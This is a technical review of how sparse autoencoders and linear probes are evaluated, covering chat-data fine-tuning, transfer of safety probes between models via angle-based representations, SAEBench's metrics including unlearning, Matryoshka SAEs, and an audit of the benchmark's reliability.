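Developers usually make a chat model by further training a base model, which only continues text. Google DeepMind trained its published SAEs for the Gemma 2 chat model on that model's activations, but the activations came from ordinary text presented as user prompts, not from the model's own conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that this was why the SAEs had missed harmful intent, so they tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones.

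Both options improved the probes by about the same amount, so they recommend the one that needs fewer resources, which is to take an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tune it on a little chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Randomly resetting some latents to make room for chat-specific concepts made no clear difference to probing. The SAEs had already been trained on the right kind of data, so the remaining gap must have other causes.

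### Carrying a probe to another model

Unrelated models are harder, because their activations may differ in length and each model has its own arrangement of directions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each activation through its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The angle between activations u and v is

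angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Suppose two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, and a new text has (0.6, 0.8). The text's angles to the anchors are 53° and 37°. In another model, suppose the anchors are at (0, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0), and the same text is at (0, 4, 3). The activations are different, but the angles are again 53° and 37°. A probe that takes angles as input can therefore run on both models. Using it on the new model only requires running the anchors through that model once, without labels.

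Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors and joined the activations from all layers into one list before computing the angles, so they didn't have to decide which layers of two models correspond. When probes from several other models were available, they chose the one that worked best across those models. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, averaged over the models that received a probe.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, trained on the same model | Angle probe, trained on the same model | Angle probe from another model |
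|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (two options) | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two options) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

On the maths problems, a probe transferred from another model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on labels from the model itself. Ordinary probes transferred between two models with activations of equal length did no better than chance, so the angles were essential.

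A separate experiment kept the same model but switched the data from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, and the reverse. Angle probes averaged an AUROC of 77.9% and ordinary probes 78.3%, so angles gave no advantage for safety monitoring on new data. Angle probes did better when the maths problems changed, scoring 75.3% against 63.0% for ordinary probes. When both the model and the maths problems changed, the angle probe still reached 70.5%. Angle probes also held up better than ordinary probes when the researchers fine-tuned a model after training the probe.

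The multiple-choice results may be less impressive than they look, because a probe could predict the correct option just by detecting which option the model is about to choose. Probes for the model's choice transferred almost perfectly. A probe that relied on the model's choice would do well on accurate models and badly on inaccurate ones, which is what Bakker and Louizos found. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion weights reached 94.8% on one with 70 billion, although a probe trained and tested on the small model reached only 68.2%. Transfer from the large model to the small one was close to chance.

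Some probes fail to transfer for reasons other than low accuracy. On GPT-OSS-20B, maths probes from other models scored 52.4%, barely above chance, while probes trained on that model reached about 78.5%. The model's representations contained the information, but the borrowed probes could not extract it. Multiple-choice probes had transferred to the same model without trouble, so success on one task did not predict success on another. A developer who borrows a safety probe would therefore need at least some labelled examples from the new model to test whether it works.

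## Benchmarks that measure several criteria at once

A method can do well on one metric and badly on another, so some researchers have built benchmarks that report several metrics side by side. SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues), the standard one for SAEs, scores each SAE on eight metrics. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) scores image and speech models on four properties. In both cases the ranking changes with the metric, so researchers disagree about whether to combine the scores into one number.

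### The design of SAEBench

SAEBench groups its eight metrics under four capabilities.

| Capability | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered, compared at similar L0 |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability |
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing, feature absorption |
| Feature disentanglement | RAVEL, unlearning, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) |

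Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the target L0 ranged from 20 to 640. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the data cannot explain differences in the scores. After some initial setup, computing all the metrics for one SAE takes just under two hours on one graphics card.

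Training details can still reverse a result. In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than newer types. After Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained ReLU SAEs, these showed the most absorption of any type. The researchers believe the original result came from a high percentage of dead latents.

Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. Karvonen and colleagues kept these tasks anyway, because they wanted to compare SAEs with one another on a wide range of criteria.

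### Making a model forget a subject

The unlearning metric measures whether editing latents can remove a model's knowledge of one subject without damaging its other knowledge. It adapts a method from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), which tested the method on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology.

The researchers count how often each latent is active on biology texts and on Wikipedia articles. They discard every latent that is active on more than a set share of the Wikipedia text, either 0.1% or 1%. They then select the 10 or 20 latents from the rest that are most often active on the biology texts. Whenever one of these is active, they replace its value with a fixed negative number between −25 and −200.

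They repeat this with 16 combinations of settings and measure accuracy on biology and on four unrelated subjects, including US history and computer science. The SAE's score is the lowest biology accuracy among the settings that keep accuracy on the unrelated subjects above 99%. Suppose three settings lower biology accuracy to 90%, 70% and 40%, and leave accuracy on the other subjects at 100%, 99.5% and 96%. The SAE's score is then 70%, because the setting that reached 40% left accuracy on the other subjects below the 99% limit. The test uses only questions that the original model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options, which removes most lucky guesses.

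Farrell and colleagues found that setting the latents to zero was ineffective and that negative values were necessary. A negative value removes a latent's contribution and also pushes the activation in the opposite direction, so the model may fail on biology questions even if the chosen latents held only part of its knowledge. In their experiments, editing many latents at once caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

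### Removing a concept from a classifier

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCR and TPP, which set latents to zero instead of making them negative.

SCR starts with a classifier that relies partly on a spurious feature. Suppose researchers train a probe to distinguish doctors from nurses, using short biographies in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The probe will learn to use both profession and gender, so it will make many mistakes on a balanced test set that also includes female doctors and male nurses. If the SAE represents gender in a few latents separate from those for profession, setting the gender latents to zero should make the probe rely only on profession, and its accuracy should rise.

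To find the gender latents, the researchers train another probe to predict gender and estimate how much each latent contributes to its output:

contribution = (d · w) × (mean value on men's biographies − mean value on women's biographies)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and w is the gender probe's list of weights. A latent with d · w = 0.5 and mean values of 3 and 1 has a contribution of 1. A latent with equal mean values contributes 0, however active it is. The researchers set the latents with the largest contributions to zero, whether positive or negative, and calculate

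SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If the biased probe scores 60% on the balanced set, an unbiased one scores 95%, and the biased one reaches 81% after the removal, SCR is 21/35 = 0.6. The score is negative if the removal lowers the probe's accuracy. The pairs in SAEBench include professors and nurses, surgeons and psychologists, and several pairs of product categories in which review sentiment takes the place of gender.

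SCR needs data with two labels per text. TPP needs only one label with several possible values, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. The researchers train a yes-or-no probe for each profession, find the latents that contribute most to it, and set them to zero. They then test all the probes again:

TPP = average drop in the targeted probe's accuracy − average drop in the other probes' accuracy

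If removing each profession's latents lowers the accuracy of its own probe by 20 percentage points on average and that of the other probes by 3, TPP is 0.17. If an SAE's latents mixed the professions, removing them would lower the accuracy of all the probes by similar amounts, and the SAE would score close to 0.

Both metrics are fast because neither requires running the language model again. But they measure what a probe can no longer read from the SAE's output, not whether the model's own behaviour changes. The scores also depend on how many latents the researchers remove. Karvonen and colleagues report results for removing 20 latents, which a person could plausibly check by hand. The ranking of SAE types stayed similar between 5 and 50 latents but not at 500.

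### How a Matryoshka SAE works

Most SAE types in the benchmark differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, also change what the SAE has to reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged 65,536 latents in five nested groups: the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all of them. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, and the training loss adds up the errors:

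loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest group and x̂₅ the one from the full SAE. The actual loss also has a small term that discourages dead latents. The smallest group has to deal with every text using few latents, which favours general concepts. Later latents can then add detail.

In the earlier example of feature absorption, the activation for "short" was (1, 1), and an ordinary SAE could leave its "starts with S" latent, which points along (1, 0), inactive on that word without increasing the loss. Now suppose the SAE is nested and its smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. That group can reconstruct "short" only with the "starts with S" latent. The squared error is 1 when the latent is active and gives the reconstruction (1, 0), but 2 when it is inactive. Absorption therefore makes the smallest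 group's reconstruction worse, so training discourages it.

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. However, it explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

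Nesting also causes a new kind of error. Suppose "short" makes up a fifth of all words starting with S, and the smallest group's latent has a value of 1 on every such word. Pointing the latent along (1, 0) gives an average squared error of 0.2. Pointing it along (1, 0.2) gives 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so training pushes the latent towards a direction that mixes a little of "short" into "starts with S". *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this mixing "hedging" and shows that it gets worse as an SAE gets narrower. The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, so the design reduces absorption but increases hedging.

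Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward gave better TPP and sparse probing scores than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, but SCR improved with larger multipliers. They expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing and could not fully explain the disagreement.

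### Results by type of SAE

At the largest width on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations slightly better, so a researcher comparing reconstruction alone would have rejected the Matryoshka SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage at an L0 above 200.

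The rankings of other SAE types also depended on the metric. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-anneal SAEs but had more absorption. ReLU SAEs recovered the least of the loss, but at an L0 above 200 they scored highest on sparse probing with one latent.

Counting the metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs lead overstates the case for them. Chanin found that two of these metrics, SCR and TPP, fail several reliability checks at standard settings. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model represents professions and other test concepts less clearly, in which case no SAE could isolate those concepts well.

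*SynthSAEBench*, which uses artificial data, provides independent support. Matryoshka SAEs detected known features best, with an F1 score of up to 0.88, despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to account for what the previous ones missed, had the best explained variance but detected the features poorly.

These results seem to conflict with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Matryoshka SAEs came last among four types on SynthSAEBench data. Part of the explanation may be that the F1 score is an average over latents, so it measures how well each latent detects some feature, while the sanity check averaged over the true features, including any that the SAE had missed. The sanity check also used an L0 of 20, and SynthSAEBench found that Matryoshka SAEs get worse at low L0, apparently because of dead latents.

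### Results by size and sparsity

For every type of SAE, larger SAEs had better reconstruction and readability scores. But absorption got worse with size for almost every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell for most types but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE splits general concepts into narrower ones, so that no small set of latents covers a whole general concept.

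SCR scores may also fall with size because removing 20 latents changes a smaller share of a larger SAE. The researchers checked this by varying the number removed from 5 to 500, and scores still tended to fall with size. ReLU SAEs were an exception, as their scores improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents but remained the lowest of any type.

*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) also found that larger ReLU SAE dictionaries helped, but only in larger models. The researchers taught four models facts about fictional authors, then tried to make them forget one author at a time by weakening the latents that were more active on that author than on the others. Selectivity is the increase in the model's loss on the author it should forget, divided by the increase on the others. Overlap is the share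 of active latents that respond to both that author and the others.

| Model | Selectivity, 4,000 / 64,000 latents | Overlap, 4,000 / 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 / 2.03 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 / 3.48 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 / 5.52 | 0.90 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 / 6.06 | 0.94 / 0.33 |

In the three larger models, selectivity rose as overlap fell, which suggests that the larger SAEs separated the authors better. But selectivity is a ratio, so increases of 0.006 and 0.001 give the same score as increases of 0.6 and 0.1. A selective edit may therefore remove very little. Hatua and colleagues also weakened between 50 and 500 latents in SAEs of every size. Five hundred latents are an eighth of the smallest SAE but less than 1% of the largest, so some of the improvement may come from gentler edits.

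No single L0 suited every metric in SAEBench. Latents were often more readable at a low L0, while a high L0 improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduced absorption. SCR and sparse probing scores were often best at intermediate values. Although RAVEL and TPP scores kept improving above 400, Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also recommend testing any new design at several values between 20 and 200, because an apparent improvement may come only from a different L0.

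### Four properties of image and speech models

Plachouras and colleagues evaluate a model's representations without an SAE. They argue that ordinary probing shows what information a representation contains but not how that information is organised. Let E(x) be the representation of an input x, F a property of the input such as its brightness, and T a change to the input such as making an image brighter.

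Informativeness is how well a small probe g predicts the property. Plachouras and colleagues report the typical error, so lower is better:

error = √(average of (g(E(x)) − F)²)

Equivariance means that a change to the input produces a corresponding, predictable change T′ in the representation:

E(T(x)) = T′(E(x))

One test, parameter prediction, uses a probe to predict the size of a change from the representations before and after it. The other, representation prediction, uses a probe to predict the new representation from the original one and the size of the change.

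Invariance means that the representation stays the same when the input changes. The formal measure is the distance between the two representations, which is zero for perfect invariance:

distance = ‖E(x) − E(T(x))‖

In the experiments, the researchers use cosine similarity instead.

Disentanglement, in its strict form, requires each number zᵢ in the representation to be independent of all the others and to correspond exactly to one property:

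I(zᵢ; all other numbers) = 0 and I(zᵢ; F) = H(zᵢ, F)

I is the mutual information between zᵢ and F, and H(zᵢ, F) is their joint entropy. These two quantities are equal only if zᵢ and F each determine the other's value. Real representations rarely meet this standard, so the researchers measure how much worse a probe for one property becomes after they change another. If a hue probe's error rises from 0.10 to 0.25 when the image gets brighter, the score is 0.15, and values near zero are better. Some loss is unavoidable, since an image with almost no colour has almost no hue left to detect.

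Models with similar probe results often differed on the other properties. The speech models Whisper and HuBERT were the best at encoding how fast a person was talking, but adding echo to the recordings changed HuBERT's representations much more than Whisper's, which stayed fairly stable. XVector, the smallest speech model, was competitive with larger ones on speech rate when the probe was a multilayer network, but a linear probe could not reliably detect changes in pitch from its representations.

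Among the image models, DINO kept hue, saturation and brightness well separated, while IJEPA and a standard vision transformer did not. In SimCLR, the separation worked in only one direction. Changing saturation had little effect on predictions of brightness, but changing brightness disrupted predictions of saturation.

The two tests of equivariance often gave conflicting results. Representations that were more informative about speech rate tended to do worse at representation prediction. Plachouras and colleagues suggest that these representations may form tight clusters with less smooth transitions between them. A simpler possible explanation is that a representation is trivial to predict if it stays the same when the input changes. Such a representation would score perfectly on representation prediction but fail at parameter prediction, so a good score on representation prediction alone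 is weak evidence of equivariance.

Like paraphrase consistency, the invariance scores need to be compared with scores for unrelated inputs, because any two images will have a high cosine similarity if all of a model's representations point in roughly the same direction.

### Missing criteria: robustness and adaptability

None of SAEBench's eight metrics measures robustness or adaptability. An SAE could score well on all of them even if training with another random seed would produce different latents, or if the SAE failed on a new kind of text. Sparse probing comes closest to measuring adaptability because it covers 35 classification tasks, but it trains every probe on 4,000 examples, so it does not show how few would be enough.

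The invariance score of Plachouras and colleagues covers a small part of robustness. They call it a "barebones proxy" because it measures stability under a controlled change, such as image compression or echo, and not performance on new kinds of data. They leave out adaptability because, they argue, it involves updating a model's weights and so is not a property of a fixed representation. But adaptability can also be defined for a fixed representation. Whitney and colleagues measured how many labels a probe needs for a new task while leaving the representation unchanged, and either benchmark could include this measurement.

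### Whether to combine the scores

Karvonen and colleagues decided against an overall score for SAEBench. Users want different things from an SAE, and the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any choice of weights would be arbitrary. An invented example with two SAEs shows how much the weights can matter.

| | Reconstruction | Readability | Disentanglement | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
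|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| SAE B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins if reconstruction counts for more. The result also depends on the scale of each metric, so equal weights are not neutral. Suppose a researcher decides that no useful SAE has a reconstruction score below 0.80 and rescales the scores so that 0.80 becomes 0 and 1.00 stays at 1. A's reconstruction score is then 0.75 and B's is 0.25, and A now wins with equal weights, by 0.62 to 0.50.

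Pareto comparison does not require weighting the metrics. One SAE beats another only if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. An SAE with scores of 0.84, 0.70 and 0.45 would lose to B, and B would also have the higher weighted average under any set of positive weights. A and B would both remain candidates, because each scores higher than the other on at least one metric.

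The more metrics there are, the less likely it is that one SAE wins on all of them. If two SAEs were equally likely to win on each metric, independently, one of them would win on all three metrics a quarter of the time, but on all eight less than 1% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, so clear winners are more common than that. Pareto comparison also ignores the size of a difference. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiment, the Matryoshka SAE did not win outright because it explained two percentage points less of the variance, even though its absorption rate was about a tenth of the other SAE's.

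There is still a case for a single number. Choosing an SAE implies a judgement about which metrics matter most, whether or not anyone writes it down. Separate scores also make selective reporting easier. SAEBench reports SCR and TPP for six numbers of latents and sparse probing for three, so its eight metrics produce at least 20 scores per SAE. If a new design were no better than an old one and each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a significant advantage by luck, 20 independent comparisons would have a 64% chance of producing at least one such result, and a paper could report only that one.

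Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the weights before they see the results and publishing the separate scores. They can also set minimum requirements on some metrics and rank the remaining candidates by another. SAEBench's unlearning metric does this. It excludes any edit that harms performance on other subjects too much, then compares the rest by biology accuracy alone.

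## How reliable the benchmarks themselves are

An SAE's benchmark score depends partly on the benchmark, for example on which texts and latents the scoring program happens to sample. Chanin, a developer of SAEBench, audited the benchmark in May 2026 with three kinds of test. The tests checked whether a metric gives nearly the same score when rerun on the same SAE, whether it gives better SAEs higher scores on artificial data with known features, and whether it separates differing SAEs by more than its own noise. Two metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed several of these tests. Most of the others were too imprecise to compare similar SAEs.

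The audit covered six evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five. It left out feature absorption, which diagnoses a single fault, and unlearning, which requires chat models.

### Rerunning a metric on the same SAE

Chanin ran each metric five times on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the evaluation.

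| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
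| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

If two SAEs were equally good, single scores for them would differ by more than the amount in the last column only 5% of the time. To calculate it, let s be the standard deviation of one score. Both scores contain noise, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With an exact value of s, the usual 95% limit would be 1.96 times that. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, and the t-distribution allows for this by raising 1.96 to 2.78:

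smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For TPP with 50 latents, this is 3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. Two equally good SAEs could score 0.06 and 0.14.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to 2.27 with three runs and to 1.46 with five. (The paper's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which omit the factor of √2.) Even with five runs, the threshold for TPP with 50 latents would be 0.031, a third of the average score.

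The noise also depends on the SAE, so a threshold from one SAE is only a rough guide to another. Chanin repeated the test on three more SAEs, for Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama, and says the standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two. But for TPP with 50 latents it varied much more, from 0.003 on Llama to 0.025 on the second Gemma SAE. For SCR with 500 latents on GPT-2, it was 0.060, which makes the smallest reliable difference larger than the average score of 0.222.

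Rerunning the benchmark on the same SAE also understates the noise in comparisons between two designs, because training the same design again produces a different SAE. Vafaii and colleagues trained each of their SAEs with five seeds. For one design, the standard deviation of the RAVEL score was 0.009, nine times the rerun noise in Chanin's test. With that much noise, the smallest reliable difference between two single training runs would be about 0.035 instead of 0.004. For one type of SAE, Ghosh and colleagues reported RAVEL scores of 0.490 after 5 million training tokens and 0.493 after 500 million, a difference of only 0.003.

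According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), most of the variance in automated interpretability scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline.

### Artificial activations with known features

A metric can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, which generates activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The program creates an activation in four steps:

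1. It draws a random number from a bell curve for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should appear in 10% of activations has a threshold of 1.28. Some of the numbers are correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, "animal", is active, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" are never active together.
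3. It gives each active feature a random strength. A child's strength also increases with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant offset.

In symbols, the activation is

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it is inactive) and b is the offset.

The hierarchy would make the lower features too rare, so the program switches them on more often in the first step. If "animal" appears in 20% of activations and "dog" should appear in 5%, the program switches "dog" on 25% of the time, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. It makes a similar correction for siblings. The most common features have a base rate of 40%, and the rarest have a base rate of 0.05%. About 34 features are active at once.

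*SynthSAEBench* scores an SAE against the true features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features the way researchers pair the latents of two SAEs, and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector of its most similar feature. Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations, and its latent is active on 90 of those and on 30 others. The latent's precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.90, so its F1 is 0.82. The two scores can differ because a latent may point in exactly the right direction but be active too often.

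No SAE scored perfectly on this data, even though every feature is a single direction. The best reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. Nonlinear features therefore can't explain the whole gap between SAEs and probes. Part of the gap may come from the SAEs' size, since they had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. *SynthSAEBench* uses this width deliberately, on the view that real SAEs are also too narrow.

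### Checking the metrics against the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five types and seven values of L0, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A sparse probing task might test whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. Autointerpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not include them in this test.

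The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the MCC. A value of +1 means that the metric and the MCC rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are reversed.

| Metric | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, using 1, 4 or 16 latents | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| TPP, removing 10, 100 or 500 latents | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
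| SCR, removing 10, 100 or 500 latents | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the ground truth reasonably well. The figures in the table come from tasks that combine a common feature with one the SAE was probably too narrow to learn. On tasks with a single common feature, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An easy probing task therefore can't show which of two good SAEs is better.

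TPP scores did not correlate with the MCC at 10 latents, the setting Chanin treats as standard. As a control, Chanin also tested features outside the 4,096 most common ones, expecting no correlation because the SAEs should not have learned them. TPP scores for these features correlated with the MCC more strongly than scores for the common features did, with a correlation of +0.42 at 10 latents.

With 10 latents, SCR did about as well as sparse probing on this measure. But Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, made from the true directions and exact strengths, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 50 or more latents were removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE keeps the unwanted concept in a single latent, so removing 50 mostly deletes useful information.

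SCR's correlation with the MCC also depended on the artificial data. It ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across three variants, in which features were rarer, more common or more variable in strength. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are imprecise.

Chanin ran a cruder test on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B by shuffling its decoder, which gave the latents the wrong directions. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero, as they should. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but with only three noisy runs this drop is not statistically reliable. Sparse probing barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790. Both depend only on when latents are active, so neither can test whether a latent's direction is right, which matters to anyone who wants to edit the model.

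### Separating SAEs that differ

For the third test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 50 or 100, and scored them at 28 points during training. When 50 or more latents were removed, both SCR and TPP fell on all four SAEs as training went on. With 10 latents removed, TPP rose but SCR still fell on both BatchTopK SAEs.

Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the metrics are wrong, because it implies that more training makes an SAE worse. Reconstruction, sparse probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability all improved over the same period, which supports that reading but doesn't prove it, because an SAE could improve in those respects while its concepts became harder to separate. The results on artificial data strengthen the case, since better SAEs scored lower on SCR there too.

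Ghosh and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. For one type of SAE, SCR fell from 0.12 after 5 million training tokens to −0.15 after 500 million, while the readability score rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are more similar than these, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups sampled at each training step. Each version had three training seeds and nine usable checkpoints, which let Chanin divide the variation in each metric into three parts.

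| Metric | Due to the version (%) | Due to the training seed (%) | Due to the checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, one latent | 27 | 8 | 65 |
| RAVEL | 25 | 26 | 49 |
| Automated interpretability | 16 | 11 | 72 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 10 | 13 | 77 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9 | 45 | 46 |
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, one latent | 5 | 71 | 24 |

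In simulations with pure noise, the first share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores had a first share above 20%. Four were basic statistics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the share of latents that are ever active. The others were RAVEL and two settings of sparse probing on 113 data sets.

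The most precise scores are therefore mostly poor measures of whether an SAE has found the right features. On artificial data, SAEs with good explained variance missed most of the true features. A low share in the table also doesn't always mean the metric is flawed, because the four versions may really be about equally readable or equally good at separating concepts.

Chanin then checked whether different metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Some disagreement is reasonable, since the metrics measure different properties, but it is harder to excuse between two versions of the same metric. On the similar SAEs, the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. The rankings A, B, C, D and D, A, C, B, for example, have that correlation.

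### Consequences for earlier rankings

Large differences between types of SAE may still hold after the audit if they appear on metrics that passed it. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs outperform other types now comes mainly from RAVEL, from known features in artificial data, and from feature absorption, which Chanin did not test.

Claims about small design changes are less reliable, especially if they come from one training run. For example, in the study that tried to balance absorption and hedging in Matryoshka SAEs, SCR and TPP scores were best at different weights for the inner groups. The audit suggests that at least one of the two metrics was misleading. Such errors can accumulate because researchers build new designs on whichever earlier one appeared best.

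Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and giving the remaining metrics more data sets and more reliable probes. Practice is mixed so far. Vafaii and colleagues used RAVEL and sparse probing on 113 data sets, and reported the spread over five training seeds. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) still uses SCR and TPP, removing between 2 and 100 latents.

The audit's tests of separation all used one layer of one language model, Gemma-2-2B. The similar SAEs trained for only 300 million tokens and may not have finished improving, and three seeds give only rough estimates of the shares in the table. The artificial data assumes that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. A metric could pass on this data and still fail on a real network, so a failure is more informative than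 a pass.

### Board games as a test with known labels

Board games avoid one of these limits because a real network learns its own representation of the board, and researchers can describe that board exactly. Karvonen and colleagues defined 768 properties for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello. Besides coverage, which is based on the best single latent for each property, they introduced a second metric, board reconstruction.

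Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that, when active, indicate some property correctly at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a property holds whenever one of the latents found for it is active. The score is the F1 of the predicted boards.

| What the researchers tested | Chess: coverage / reconstruction | Othello: coverage / reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
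| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

The SAEs did much better on reconstruction than on coverage. A latent that is active only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4 is a poor detector of knights on f3, because it misses most of them. But it is precise, and together with other such latents it can be used to reconstruct the board. Judging the SAEs by coverage alone would understate how much information about the board they preserved.

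The game metrics also showed differences that the usual ones did not. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on loss recovered and L0, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction. Part of this advantage may be automatic, because coverage is based on the best match among all the latents, and a larger SAE offers more candidates.

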